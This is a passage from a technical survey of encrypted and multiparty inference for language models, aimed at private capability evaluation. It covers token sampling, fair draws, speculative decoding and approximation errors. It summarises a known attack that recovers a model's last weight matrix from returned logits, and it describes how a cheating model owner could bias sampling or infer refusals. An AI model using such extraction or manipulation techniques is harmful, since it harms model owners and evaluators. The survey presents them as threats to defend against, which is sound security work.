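Their main contribution is a formula for the number of bootstraps. The owner never decrypts anything, so the level of every ciphertext depends only on public information such as the model's dimensions and the length of the text. For GPT-2 small without optimizations, a decoding step takes 96Cn + 731C + 54 bootstraps, where n is the length of the text in tokens and C is the number of ciphertexts that hold it, at 16 tokens each. For a 33-token text, C is 3 and the formula gives 11,751, which is exactly what they measured. An owner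 could therefore tell an evaluator in advance how long a run will take.

Kanpak and Unat reduce the number of bootstraps. They first skip those that can't affect the output, such as bootstraps for scores that the mask sets to zero, which leaves 10,023. They then pack several sets of attention scores into one ciphertext before bootstrapping it, which leaves 2,535. This works because the scores fill thousands of slots with only a few dozen different values. An encrypted key-value cache brings the number down to 1,072.

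AR-HE is projected to need 4,260 bootstraps and at least 26 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B. Cachemir needs roughly 450 to 670 bootstraps for the same model, and each takes about a third as long, even on an A100, an older GPU. Memory is a bigger obstacle. With the cache, one H100 has room for four text ciphertexts, or 64 tokens, so AR-HE can't yet produce a long answer even with GPT-2.

Kanpak and Unat found that letting the client choose the tokens saves the owner only 2.2% of its running time, but in their example the client has to stay online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens. This is a small burden for an evaluator, whose computer can answer automatically.

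Leaving the evaluator out of the generation loop does have a security benefit. CKKS decryption returns slightly inexact numbers, and a known attack can recover the secret key from them. An evaluator who sent raw decrypted logits back to the owner, perhaps to settle a dispute about a score, could therefore expose its prompts. In AR-HE, the evaluator decrypts only the finished answer and returns nothing. The owner's logits also stay encrypted, whereas in the other systems the evaluator receives all the logits for every token.

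## Choosing the next token without revealing the scores

After the last layer, the scores for the next token (logits) are secret shares or ciphertexts, and a selection rule has to turn them into one token. In most of the FHE systems above, the evaluator decrypts all the logits and picks the token on its own computer. This takes almost no time and works with any rule, but the evaluator sees more than 100,000 scores for every token. If the owner wants to withhold the scores, the parties have to run the selection rule under encryption at every step.

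### Who may see what

The model computes its logits as z = Wh, where h is a list of d numbers representing the text so far and W is a weight matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. For Llama-3-8B, z has 128,256 entries but d is only 4,096, so every logit vector is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of W.

If a model has three tokens, width d = 1 and W equal to the column (1, 2, 3), its logits might be (2, 4, 6) for one prompt and (5, 10, 15) for another. An evaluator who sees both can tell that d is 1 and that W is some multiple of (1, 2, 3). For Llama-3-8B, an evaluator needs slightly more than 4,096 logit vectors to learn the width, and to learn W up to an unknown 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Three answers of 2,000 tokens provide 6,000 vectors.

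*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes such an attack, which recovered the last weight matrix of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, using the limited scores that OpenAI's public interface returned. That is one layer out of many, but an owner with a secret architecture may still object. Withholding logits protects less in a model such as GPT-2, which also uses W as its table of input vectors. An evaluator who holds that table to prepare its own inputs already has W.

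The owner should see neither the logits nor the token, because it could usually infer the question from the answer. The random number used to sample a token is less sensitive. The owner learns nothing from it as long as the logits and the token stay hidden, but an evaluator who knows both the number and the token learns a little about the model's probabilities.

### Finding the highest score

The simplest rule, argmax, picks the token with the highest logit. If the vocabulary is "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits 2, 1 and 0.1, argmax picks "yes". It doesn't need softmax, because softmax doesn't change the order of the scores.

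Under MPC, the parties can run the knockout tournament that PUMA uses inside softmax, but they also have to track which token each score belongs to. Each comparison of two scores x and y gives a shared bit b, which is 1 if x is larger. The winning score is b·x + (1 − b)·y, and the parties compute the winner's token number the same way. Every entry except the winner loses exactly once, so n entries take n − 1 comparisons in log₂ n levels, rounded up. For a vocabulary of 128,256, that is 128,255 comparisons in 17 levels.

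With CipherGPT's comparison protocol, one argmax over 64-bit scores takes up to about 146 MB of traffic and 102 rounds. At a one-way delay of 5 ms, the rounds alone add about half a second per token. SIGMA's 935-byte keys move most of the traffic to preprocessing. Each party then uses up 120 MB of keys per token, or 240 GB for a 2,000-token answer, about 2% of the 12 TB estimated earlier for the rest of the computation.

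Tournaments are slow under FHE because each tournament level needs a polynomial that imitates a jump from 0 to 1, and such polynomials use many ciphertext levels. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (Avitan, Baruch and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparisons with a method called CutMax. In each round, the owner subtracts the mean from every score, divides by the standard deviation times a constant c, adds 1, and raises the result to an odd power. High scores grow and the rest shrink towards zero. With c = 1 and a third power, one round leaves "yes" with 93% of the total, "no" with 7% and "maybe" with almost nothing. After a second round, "yes" has 99.5%.

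CutMax took 4.6 seconds on one H100 to select a token from a vocabulary of 151,936, and it chose the right token for all 100 test prompts. Avitan and colleagues report a 35-fold speedup over NEXUS, but they get their NEXUS time of 162.8 seconds by multiplying its published 5.09 seconds per input by a batch size of 32. An evaluator with enough prompts to fill the batch would see almost no speedup per prompt, although NEXUS used four older GPUs. CutMax's 4.6 seconds is a small addition to a decoding step that takes one to several minutes.

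### Drawing at random

Most chat systems sample instead of always taking the top token. They first divide the logits by a temperature T. At T = 1, "yes", "no" and "maybe" have probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10%. At T = 0.5, they have 86%, 12% and 2%. If both parties know T, each can scale its own shares. In CipherGPT, only the owner knows T and applies it by multiplying encrypted values, which takes 18 ms for 100 candidates. Evaluators would normally want to set T themselves, because the temperature is a condition of the test.

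The standard way to sample is to add up the probabilities p₁, p₂, … into cumulative sums and draw a random number u between 0 and 1:

s_i = p₁ + … + p_i, and the chosen token is the i with s_(i−1) ≤ u < s_i.

In the example, the sums are 0.66, 0.90 and 1. A draw of u = 0.72 falls between the first two, so the token is "no". In Hou and colleagues' protocol, the parties compare u with every sum except the last and get the secret bits 1 and 0. They put a 1 in front and a 0 at the end, which gives (1, 1, 0, 0). Taking the exclusive-or of neighbouring bits, which needs no communication, gives (0, 1, 0), where the 1 marks "no". For K candidates this takes K − 1 comparisons, which can all run at once. With 100 candidates, the draw took 7.8 ms and 0.11 MB.

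The parties must first compute a softmax, though, and over the whole vocabulary that includes another search for the maximum. CipherGPT rounds probabilities down to multiples of 1/4,096, so a token with a probability below 1/4,096 is practically never chosen. An evaluator looking for rare behaviour should ask for a finer scale.

The Gumbel-max trick avoids the softmax. The parties draw a separate uniform number U_i for every token, turn it into noise, and take the argmax:

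token = argmax (z_i + G_i), with G_i = −ln(−ln U_i).

*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2022) gives the proof that this method selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. If the three draws are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, the noise is 0.37, 2.25 and 0.09, the totals are 2.37, 3.25 and 0.19, and "no" wins. Multiplying the noise by T has the same effect as dividing the logits by T. At T = 0.5, "yes" would win with 2.18 against 2.13 for "no".

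Gumbel-max needs the same 128,255 comparisons in 17 levels as argmax, plus 128,256 noise values per token. The evaluator must not see the noise, because if it knew both the noise and the winning token, it could bound the difference between the winner's logit and each of the other 128,255 logits. In Avitan and colleagues' version, the owner adds unencrypted noise to encrypted logits, so the evaluator sees only the result.

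### Top-k and top-p

Sampling from the whole vocabulary occasionally picks a very unlikely token, which can derail the text. Top-k sampling therefore keeps only the k highest scores. CipherGPT has the first published secure protocol for it, which takes two steps:

- The parties shuffle the shared scores twice. Each party chooses the order for one shuffle, so neither knows the final order.
- They then search for the top k. They take the last score as a pivot, compare all others with it, and reveal the results. Because of the shuffle, these show only how many scores lie above the pivot, and not which tokens they belong to. The parties continue with the group that contains the boundary between the top k and the rest.

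Suppose the shuffled scores are 3, 9, 1, 7 and 5, and the parties want the top two. Comparing the other four scores with 5 and dropping the smaller ones leaves 5, 9 and 7, which is one too many. Comparing 5 and 9 with 7 then leaves 7 and 9, for a total of six comparisons in two passes.

The standard formula for this kind of search predicts that selecting 100 of GPT-2's 50,257 scores takes about 102,000 comparisons in 16 passes on average. Each comparison of CipherGPT's 37-bit numbers uses up to 657 bytes, so the total should be up to 67 MB. The measured 84.8 MB is higher, but it averages only five runs, and the number of comparisons varies a lot with the random pivots.

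| Step for one GPT-2 token in CipherGPT | Seconds | MB |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle of 50,257 scores | 4.00 | 51.3 |
| Search for the top 100 | 1.28 | 84.8 |
| Temperature and truncation | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Softmax over 100 scores | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Cumulative-sum draw | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Total | 5.58 | 137.7 |

These times are for a single processor thread on a fast local network. Elsewhere in the paper, Hou and colleagues report 3.28 seconds for the shuffle and search together instead of 5.28, with the same traffic. The figures differ by exactly two seconds, so one is probably a misprint.

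Selecting the next token takes only 0.4% of CipherGPT's 24 minutes per token, but that share is small partly because CipherGPT reprocesses 256 tokens for each one it generates. A key-value cache would reduce the rest of the work but not the selection. Over 2,000 tokens, selection takes about three hours and uses about 275 GB of communication, and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would increase both about 2.5-fold.

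Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the set in the example is "yes" and "no", which together have just over 90% of the probability. The direct method sorts the whole vocabulary, which takes about 2.7 million comparisons with a shuffle and quicksort. It would be much faster to run top-k first and sort only the 100 tokens it keeps, which takes about 650 more comparisons after top-k. The result would differ slightly whenever the full top-p set has more than 100 tokens.

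| Rule, vocabulary of 128,256 | Comparisons | Levels in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 128,255 | 17 |
| Gumbel-max | 128,255 | 17 |
| Cumulative sum over the whole vocabulary (half of the comparisons for the softmax maximum) | 256,510 | 18 |
| Top-100, then cumulative sum | about 258,000 | about 25 |
| Top-p with a full sort | about 3 million | dozens |

Avitan and colleagues propose a top-p method for FHE that needs only one CutMax. It adds Beta-distributed noise, which always lies between 0 and 1, to the logits. In 100,000 draws with p = 0.9, the method never picked a token outside the top-p set, while plain Gumbel-max did so 9.3% of the time. But a rule that always picks the top token would also pass this test. In the example, "no" scores a full point below "yes", so noise of at most 1 can never put it ahead, although correct top-p sampling should pick it 27% of the time. An evaluator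 measuring how often a model gives a dangerous answer can't use a sampler that changes that frequency.

### A draw that neither party controls

In CipherGPT, the evaluator chooses the random number alone. In *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (Rho, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the owner draws it in the clear and runs the cumulative-sum method on encrypted probabilities. Both choices are acceptable under the semi-honest assumption, but a cheating owner could put words that begin a refusal at the start of the vocabulary and always draw a number close to zero. The protocol would then start a refusal whenever the model gave one a noticeable probability.

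With secret shares, a fair draw adds almost no overhead. Each party picks its own share at random, and the draw is the sum of the shares. If the evaluator picks 71 and the owner picks 58, the sum modulo 100 is 29, so u is 0.29. The result is uniform if at least one party picks honestly, and neither party knows its value.

FHE has no convenient way to take the remainder, so it's easier to make the draw in plaintext. The evaluator first sends a commitment, a hash of its number and some random padding, which fixes the number without revealing it. The owner then sends its own number, and the evaluator reveals what it committed to. Without the commitment, whoever went second could choose the sum. The owner also has to fix the order of the vocabulary before it learns any draws.

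To allow a later audit, each party can commit to a secret seed before the evaluation and derive all its random numbers from it. Afterwards, the parties give both seeds to an auditor, who recomputes every draw. If the auditor also has the weights and the prompts, it can rerun the model without encryption and check that each draw leads to the recorded token. This would expose a party that used different numbers than it committed to. A few mismatches wouldn't prove cheating, because the secure run's approximations can change the token when a draw falls very close to a boundary between two tokens. The evaluator should not receive the owner's seed, because it could combine the draws with the tokens to bound the model's probabilities.

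### From a hidden token to the next input

The chosen token must be converted to its embedding vector before the next step can begin. An evaluator who learns the token can look up the vector if it has the embedding table, but for Llama-3-8B this requires giving the evaluator 525 million weights.

CipherGPT keeps the table secret. The owner uses its own key to encrypt each row and sends all the rows once. For each token, the evaluator picks the matching ciphertext, adds random numbers to it and returns it. The owner decrypts the result without learning which row it is, and the two parties then hold shares of the vector. Looking up 256 tokens took 0.285 seconds and 8.38 MB of communication, or about 33 KB per token. If the rows are the same size in the first transfer, sending the whole table takes about 1.6 GB for GPT-2.

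If neither party may know the token, the protocol multiplies the whole embedding table by a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. In *MERGE*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured these lookups for GPT-2 in CrypTen with texts of 128 tokens. The lookups took 321 seconds and sent 71 GB, nearly a quarter of the total time and traffic.

MERGE, which they first released in 2023, skips the lookup. It feeds the model's last hidden vector, from which the model would normally compute the logits, back in as the next input. This cuts embedding time from 321 to 5 seconds and embedding traffic from 71.41 to 1.15 GB. But the owner has to retrain the model so that its output vectors resemble input vectors. On a dialogue benchmark, GPT-2's similarity to the reference texts (BERTScore, where 1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.924 to 0.916 with this change alone, and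 to 0.898 with MERGE's other simplifications. Without retraining, it fell to 0.686.

In MERGE, the sampled token also has no effect on the next step. If the model favors "yes" but "no" is sampled, the evaluator reads "no", while the model continues from the same vector it would have used after "yes". This makes the retrained model a poor substitute for the model under test.

Much of the traffic that MERGE avoids may be unnecessary. The two parties each send a masked copy of GPT-2's table, and the two copies total 618 MB. Sending both copies 124 times would account for almost exactly the measured 71.41 GB (counting a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes), and sending them twice gives MERGE's 1.15 GB. CrypTen therefore seems to resend the masked table for nearly every token, as it does with the other weights. Sending it once would avoid most of this traffic without changing the model.

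Under FHE, the one-hot vector is only approximate, so the next input is a blend of several tokens' embeddings. Rho and colleagues sharpen the vector with the polynomial 3x² − 2x³, which in one case raised the largest entry from 0.929 to 0.986. Because the blending mostly affects neighbouring tokens, they also reorder the vocabulary so that neighbours have similar meanings. In Llama-2-7B, this raised the average cosine similarity between neighbours from 0.024 to 0.271. They ran the method without encryption for the 1,500-token texts in their tests.

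### When to stop

A model ends its answer by choosing a special stop token. If the parties halt there, the owner learns how long the answer was. A refusal often takes a few dozen tokens and a laboratory plan a thousand or more, so an owner who counts decoding steps could estimate how many prompts the model refused.

The remedy is to generate every answer to the same fixed length. An evaluator who sees the tokens can keep feeding in dummy tokens after the stop token and discard the output. In Rho and colleagues' method, the owner can't recognise the stop token, so the owner always generates the full length and the user gets everything at the end.

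Each dummy token takes as long as a real one. Padding a 600-token answer to 2,000 adds 1,400 steps, or 33 hours at Cachemir's figure of 84 seconds per step. Rounding up to the next multiple of 500 adds only 400 steps, or about nine hours, but lets the owner see which range the answer's length falls in. An evaluator who batches many prompts into the same ciphertexts can partly hide the length of each answer without extra steps, because the whole batch runs until its longest answer ends.

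## Checking several draft tokens in one secure step

Each secure decoding step described so far produces one token. Li, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes*, measured how much longer a step takes when it processes several tokens at once. They timed a layer of FLAN-T5-XL, a Google model with three billion parameters, under a two-party hybrid protocol at 1,000 Mbps with a one-way delay of 10 ms. Four tokens took about as long as one, eight took 1.2 times as long, and 16 took 1.5 times as long. Their method, POST (public decoding and secure verification), uses this small increase in time to get several tokens out of one step.

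### Why eight tokens take little longer than one

All the draft tokens share the same communication rounds, so checking more of them adds no waiting for messages. Computation grows slowly because each GPT-2 token fills only 768 of a ciphertext's 8,192 slots, which lets one ciphertext hold ten tokens. Traffic for the nonlinear layers grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but for a handful of tokens it is a small part of the total.

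Li and colleagues also timed one layer of Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer chat model, with four and eight tokens on each of two networks. These four timings are just enough to estimate the split, assuming traffic is proportional to the number of tokens and the rounds and computation are the same on both networks.

| Network (one-way delay) | Tokens | Measured seconds per layer | Waiting, estimated | Computing, estimated | Sending, estimated |
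|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps, 10 ms | 4 | 7.11 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 Gbps, 10 ms | 8 | 8.67 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| 400 Mbps, 40 ms | 4 | 20.32 | 16.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 400 Mbps, 40 ms | 8 | 22.49 | 16.8 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

The estimate implies about 420 rounds per layer. It also explains why extra tokens add the least relative time on connections with long delays. Across four networks, three models and two software frameworks, checking 16 tokens took 1.07 to 1.77 times as long as checking one, and the ratio was lowest at the longest delay.

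The effect is weaker for larger models. Vicuna-7B uses 4,096 numbers per token, so two tokens already fill a ciphertext, and its time on the faster network rises by 22% when the number of tokens goes from four to eight. A model with 16,384 numbers per token would fill two ciphertexts with a single token and would save only waiting time. FHE systems such as Cachemir have almost no communication rounds for the tokens to share, and Cachemir already fills its empty slots with copies of the token.

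### Drafts from a public model

The model normally needs each token before it can compute the next, so checking several tokens at once requires drafting them first. In POST, the evaluator drafts the next few tokens by running a small public model on its own computer. The parties then run the private model on all the drafts in one secure pass, which gives the private model's probabilities at every position. A secure test accepts the drafts before the first rejection, and the evaluator draws a replacement for the rejected one. If the test accepts every draft, the evaluator draws an extra token from the private model's probabilities for the next position.

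The acceptance rule comes from Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. Let q(x) be the public model's probability for the drafted token x and p(x) the private model's. The test accepts x with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x)).

After a rejection, the replacement comes from a distribution proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which covers the tokens that the public model underrated.

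Suppose the private model gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10%, while the public model gives 50%, 10% and 40%. The test always accepts "yes" and "no", and accepts "maybe" a quarter of the time, so it rejects 40% × 75% = 30% of drafts. The public model's probability is 16 points too low for "yes" and 14 points too low for "no", so the replacement is "yes" with probability 16/30 and "no" with probability 14/30. In total, "yes" appears 50% + 16% = 66% of the time, "no" 10% + 14% = 24%, and "maybe" 40% × 25% = 10%, which exactly matches the private model.

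The same reasoning holds for any two models. A token x appears as an accepted draft with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)), and as a replacement with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). These add up to p(x), so a bad public model can't change how often the private model gives a dangerous answer, though it makes the test reject more drafts. The evaluator can therefore use a draft model from the owner without trusting its quality, as long as it runs the model offline.

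The average acceptance rate α determines the speed. If the test accepts each draft independently with probability α, a step with γ drafts produces on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With four drafts and α = 0.7, the test accepts the first draft 70% of the time, the first two 49%, the first three 34% and all four 24%. These add up to 1.77 accepted drafts, and the extra token brings the total to 2.77 per step. A 2,000-token answer would then take about 720 steps.

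More draft tokens don't always speed up generation. At α = 0.7, eight drafts yield 3.20 tokens per step and 16 yield 3.33, but the steps take 1.2 and 1.5 times as long as an ordinary decoding step. This gives 2.67 and 2.22 times the output of ordinary decoding per unit of time, so four drafts would be best.

### The acceptance test

Computing p(x)/q(x) on secret shares would require division. Li and colleagues avoid this by having the evaluator draw a random number r between 0 and 1 and reject the draft if r × q(x) is at least p(x). The evaluator knows r and q(x), so it can compute the product on its own. For the draft "maybe" above, r = 0.72 gives a product of 0.288, which is larger than p(x) = 0.10, so the test rejects it. With r = 0.2, the product is 0.08, and the test accepts it.

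The owner must not learn which token the evaluator drafted. In POST, the owner masks its shares of all the scores with the same random number, and the evaluator retrieves the masked share it needs by oblivious transfer. Reusing the mask is safe because the evaluator sees only one of the masked shares. The parties then make one comparison per draft token, whereas a direct protocol would compare the scores for all 32,000 vocabulary entries and let the evaluator pick one result.

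| Network (one-way delay) | Drafts | Direct test (s) | POST's test (s) | Secure pass through 32 layers (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps, 10 ms | 4 | 14.78 | 1.19 | 228 |
| 1 Gbps, 10 ms | 8 | 28.26 | 1.45 | 277 |
| 400 Mbps, 40 ms | 4 | 24.44 | 3.04 | 650 |
| 400 Mbps, 40 ms | 8 | 46.62 | 4.12 | 720 |

The last column is the measured time for one Vicuna-7B layer multiplied by 32. The direct test would add 4 to 10% to a step, and POST's version adds about 0.5%.

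### How much faster POST runs

Li and colleagues tested three pairs of models on database queries, school mathematics, Python code and questions about finance. They first trained the public models to imitate the private ones, and called this alignment. About a million tokens of the private model's output were enough for the training, and would cost roughly $10 at commercial prices. The next table gives the range over the four tasks for the larger public model in each pair. The last two columns are estimates from the formula above, assuming eight draft tokens and a step that takes 1.2 times as long.

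| Private model | Public model | Acceptance before alignment | Acceptance after alignment | Tokens per step | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | LLaMA-160M | 30–58% | 59–69% | 2.4–3.1 | 2.0–2.6 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | T5-efficient-base | 30–58% | 62–80% | 2.6–4.3 | 2.2–3.6 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | FLAN-T5-base | 64–82% | 75–84% | 3.7–4.9 | 3.1–4.1 |

The paper reports measured speedups of 2.1 to 6.0 times, with similar results on both networks. The lower end fits the estimates, but the upper end is hard to explain. Even with 16 draft tokens and the highest acceptance rate in the tests, 84%, the formula gives only 5.9 tokens per step, and a step with 16 draft tokens takes longer than an ordinary one. Uneven acceptance may explain part of the gap. Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*, prove that applying the formula to the average rate gives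 a lower bound, because easy stretches of text gain more than hard ones lose. Li and colleagues give a lower range of 2 to 5 times in their conference slides.

With four draft tokens per step and the 67% acceptance rate for Python code, Vicuna-7B would need about 770 steps, or 49 hours, to generate a 2,000-token answer on the faster network. Without drafts, the answer would take about five days. Neither figure includes the prefill.

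An evaluator could probably do better with a larger public draft model. In ordinary computing, the draft model has to be small because drafting takes time. When Leviathan and colleagues translated text with an 11-billion-parameter model, replacing a 77-million-parameter draft model with an 800-million-parameter one raised acceptance from 62% to 71% but cut the speedup from 2.6 to 1.4 times. Under secure computation, drafting takes a tiny fraction of each step's time, so a larger draft model would add very little delay. Ordinary servers also gain less from the same acceptance rate. At 80%, *Inference economics of language models* estimates 66% more throughput for Llama 3 70B at a fixed cost per token, whereas a secure step with four drafts would produce 3.4 tokens instead of one.

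The test compares the two models' probabilities for the same token, so both must use the same vocabulary. If the private model has its own vocabulary, there may be no public model that shares it, and the owner would then have to supply the draft model.

Rejected drafts still use traffic and correlated randomness. A step with four drafts processes five tokens, because the last token of the previous step isn't in the cache yet. At 2.77 output tokens per step, the parties process 1.8 tokens for each one they keep. Under SIGMA, this would raise the earlier estimate of 12 TB of keys for a 2,000-token answer to about 21 TB.

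### Slower where the private model is better

A capability test looks for things that the private model can do and public models can't, which is where the private model and a public draft model should disagree most. Leviathan and colleagues show that the acceptance rate equals the overlap between the two models' distributions, the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over the vocabulary. According to Sandler and colleagues, if the private model predicts a kind of text almost perfectly, the acceptance rate is close to a score for how well the draft model predicts it. A weak draft model paired with an expert private model therefore gets few drafts accepted.

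Measured acceptance rates differ fairly little between kinds of text. Sandler and colleagues found 62.5% acceptance in English and 54.5% in Japanese when GPT-2 drafted for the larger GPT-2 XL. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, used a 1.1-billion-parameter model to draft for Llama-2-7B and found 56.5% for chat, 53.8% for code and 51.8% for mathematics. Counting the extra token, these rates give about 2.1 tokens per step for chat and 1.9 for mathematics. Abdellatif's study is small, with 50 prompts per category and answers of at most 64 tokens.

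Neither study covers a task that the private model can do and the draft model can't do at all. A plan for a cyberattack would still contain a lot of ordinary English and standard code, which a public model can predict, so the acceptance rate would probably not collapse. But if it fell to 30%, four drafts would yield 1.4 tokens per step instead of 2.8. If the test rejected every draft, a step with eight drafts would produce one token and take 1.2 times as long as ordinary decoding, according to Li and colleagues' timings, although they describe this worst case as no slower. Eight drafts are faster than ordinary decoding only above an acceptance rate of about 17%, and 16 drafts only above 33%.

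Alignment may not help with these prompts either. The evaluator can't collect training data by sending its secret prompts to the owner unencrypted, so the draft model has to learn from public text on other subjects. The safest estimate of running time would use the acceptance rate from before alignment.

### What each side learns

The evaluator learns which drafts the test rejected and receives the private model's full distribution at one position per step, from which it draws the extra token. Li and colleagues argue that this reveals less than standard secure decoding, where the client sees a distribution for every token, but it reveals more than releasing only the finished text. At 2.77 tokens per step, an answer of 2,000 tokens reveals about 720 full distributions instead of 2,000, which slows the attack on the last weight matrix described in the previous section but does not prevent it.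 POST also reveals the test results for drafts after the first rejection, which give the evaluator hints about how the private model would continue text that never became part of the answer.

The owner learns nothing from the acceptance test itself, but updating the cache afterwards can leak information. After a rejection, the keys and values of the discarded drafts must be deleted, and the published algorithm has no step for this. If the evaluator tells the owner how many to delete, the owner learns how many drafts the test accepted at each step. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) studies such patterns in ordinary, unencrypted services and treats them as a risk to users' private inputs. In an evaluation, long runs of accepted drafts might point to a refusal, which usually consists of stock phrases, and many rejections might point to an answer that public models couldn't have given.

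The parties could instead leave the rejected entries in the cache and use a secret mask to keep later tokens from attending to them. The owner would then see the cache grow by five entries at every step, however many drafts were accepted. With four drafts and 70% acceptance, this makes the cache for the answer 1.8 times as large, and the softmax has to cover all of it, including the rejected entries. The evaluator would also have to fix the number of steps, because the owner could infer from an early finish that many drafts were accepted.

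### Many prompts at once

An evaluator with hundreds of prompts can fill the empty slots without drafts by taking one token from each of several prompts. If a step with eight prompts took 1.2 times as long as a step with one, as it does with eight drafts, the evaluator would generate text 6.7 times as fast, and no tokens would be rejected. The actual gain is likely to be smaller because each prompt has its own cache, whereas drafts share one, and separate caches make the attention products harder to pack.

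Batching makes each answer take longer to arrive. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) tested a small image classifier under homomorphic encryption. Increasing the batch from 32 images to 512 lowered the time per image from 29.25 to 8.86 seconds, but the implied time for the whole batch rose from about 16 minutes to 76.

The Vicuna-7B timings allow a rough comparison for text. On the faster network, each token beyond the fourth adds 0.39 seconds per layer. If this held for a batch of 64 prompts, a step would take about 16 minutes, and all 64 answers of 2,000 tokens would be ready after 23 days. POST with four drafts would take about 130 days to produce them one after another, but the first would be ready after two days. Batching does not speed up a single long task, and its traffic grows with every prompt, which limits the batch size on a slow connection.

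Drafts and batches can be combined, but they take up the same slots. Eight prompts with four drafts each would put 40 tokens into every step, well beyond the 16 that Li and colleagues tested, and the number of accepted drafts would differ between prompts. It makes more sense to fill the slots with prompts when there are many short questions, and with drafts when there is one long answer.

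## How approximation errors affect long outputs

A secure protocol rounds numbers differently from the owner's ordinary servers and replaces some functions with approximations, so its logits are slightly different. This hardly matters for a multiple-choice question unless two options are almost tied. In a long answer, though, a single changed token becomes part of the input for every later token.

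### Where the errors come from

Secure protocols store fractions as whole numbers with a fixed scale. With PUMA's scale of 2^18, the smallest step is about 0.000004. The rounding error is the same size for all numbers, so it barely affects a value of 30 but can turn 0.000001 into zero. A larger scale gives finer steps but leaves less room for large numbers. CryptoGen must fit each number, including its fraction, into about 29 bits, while PUMA has 64.

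Truncation, which removes the extra scaling factor after a multiplication, can add its own error. Suppose two parties hold shares of 47 modulo 100 and want to drop the last digit, which should leave 4. If each party drops the last digit of its share, shares of 23 and 24 become 2 and 2, which add up to the correct 4. But shares of 18 and 29 become 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Shares of 87 and 60 also represent 47, because 147 reduces to 47, but they become 8 and 6, which add up to 14. This larger error is rare when the modulus is much bigger than the secret. However, a decoding step of a seven-billion-parameter model truncates millions of numbers, so a carefully designed protocol uses extra messages to prevent it.

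Softmax, normalization, and GELU or SiLU introduce approximation errors because the protocol replaces them with polynomials or with repeated multiplications that converge toward the exact value. CryptoGen computes GELU with a degree-four polynomial between −3.2 and 3.2, and uses 0 below that range and x above it.

The last source of error is encryption noise. CKKS mixes noise into the final digits of every number, and each operation adds a little more. BFV, the scheme in CryptoGen, by contrast computes exactly on whole numbers as long as the noise stays within its budget.

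### An input outside the valid range

PUMA approximates eˣ by (1 + x/32)³². The inputs are scores minus the largest score, so they are never above zero. At x = −1 the formula gives 0.362, close to the true 0.368, and it falls to zero at −32, as it should. Below −32 the number in brackets is negative, but the even power makes the result positive, so it rises again as x decreases. At −63 the formula gives 0.362, the same as at −1. At −85 it gives about ten million, so a token that should get no attention gets practically all of it.

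Such inputs can occur. In a profile of Llama-3-8B, *Cachemir* lists softmax inputs between −17.6 and 67.5 for block 31, a gap of about 85 if both extremes fall in the same row. PUMA's cutoff at −14, described earlier, prevents the problem with one comparison per score. Comparisons are slow under FHE, so FHE systems usually measure the input range on sample text and fit their approximations to that range.

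An approximation that doesn't fit the range of its inputs can produce enormous errors. *Cachemir* reports the precision of three FHE systems on Llama-3-8B's inputs as the negative logarithm of the typical error. If these figures are in bits, the softmax in THOR, which Cachemir adopts, has an error of about 0.00003. The softmax in MOAI has an error of about 150,000, although every correct output lies between 0 and 1. MOAI's softmax uses 20 multiplication levels and THOR's uses 43, so a faster softmax may simply be inaccurate.

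Normalization has a similar limit. It needs a reciprocal, which Cachemir computes by an iteration equivalent to y ← y(2 − xy). For x = 0.5 and a starting guess of 1, this gives 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992, approaching the correct 2. For x = 2.5, it gives −0.5, −1.625 and −9.85, and diverges. Cachemir scales the inputs so that the largest is just below 1. With this starting guess, the iteration would fail on an input more than about twice the expected maximum.

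The measured range depends on the sample text, and *Cachemir* seems to use the same two data sets to measure the range and to test accuracy. An evaluator's prompts may contain unusual code, rare languages or strings designed to break a model, any of which could push values outside that range. The owner can't see this happen under encryption. The evaluator would see only a garbled answer, which it might mistake for a lack of ability in the model.

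### Shrinking the outliers

The range problem is worse in larger models because a few of their internal values are far larger in magnitude than the rest. In block 31 of Llama-3-8B, the inputs to SiLU have a standard deviation of 1.28, but the lowest is −31.6, about 25 standard deviations from the mean.

*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* uses prepended tokens and a rotation to handle two different kinds of outlier in Llama-2-7B. One kind appears when the model first processes certain special tokens. Prepending these tokens and computing their keys and values in advance makes the extreme values occur before the encrypted computation begins.

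The other kind occurs in particular coordinates of the model's vectors, which are large for almost any text. The rotation reduces these values. For example, if a vector is (10, 0) and the next operation multiplies it by the weights (3, 4), the result is 30. Rotating both by the same angle turns them into (7.07, 7.07) and (−0.71, 4.95). The product is still 30, but the largest input falls from 10 to 7.07. With 4,096 coordinates, a single spike of 300 could shrink to less than 5. The owner builds the rotation into the weights beforehand, so it adds no encrypted computation.

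The table shows the largest outputs of two matrix products in Llama-2-7B.

| Matrix product | Unchanged | Prepended tokens | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the feed-forward block | 310.56 | 12.14 | 14.86 | 1.92 |
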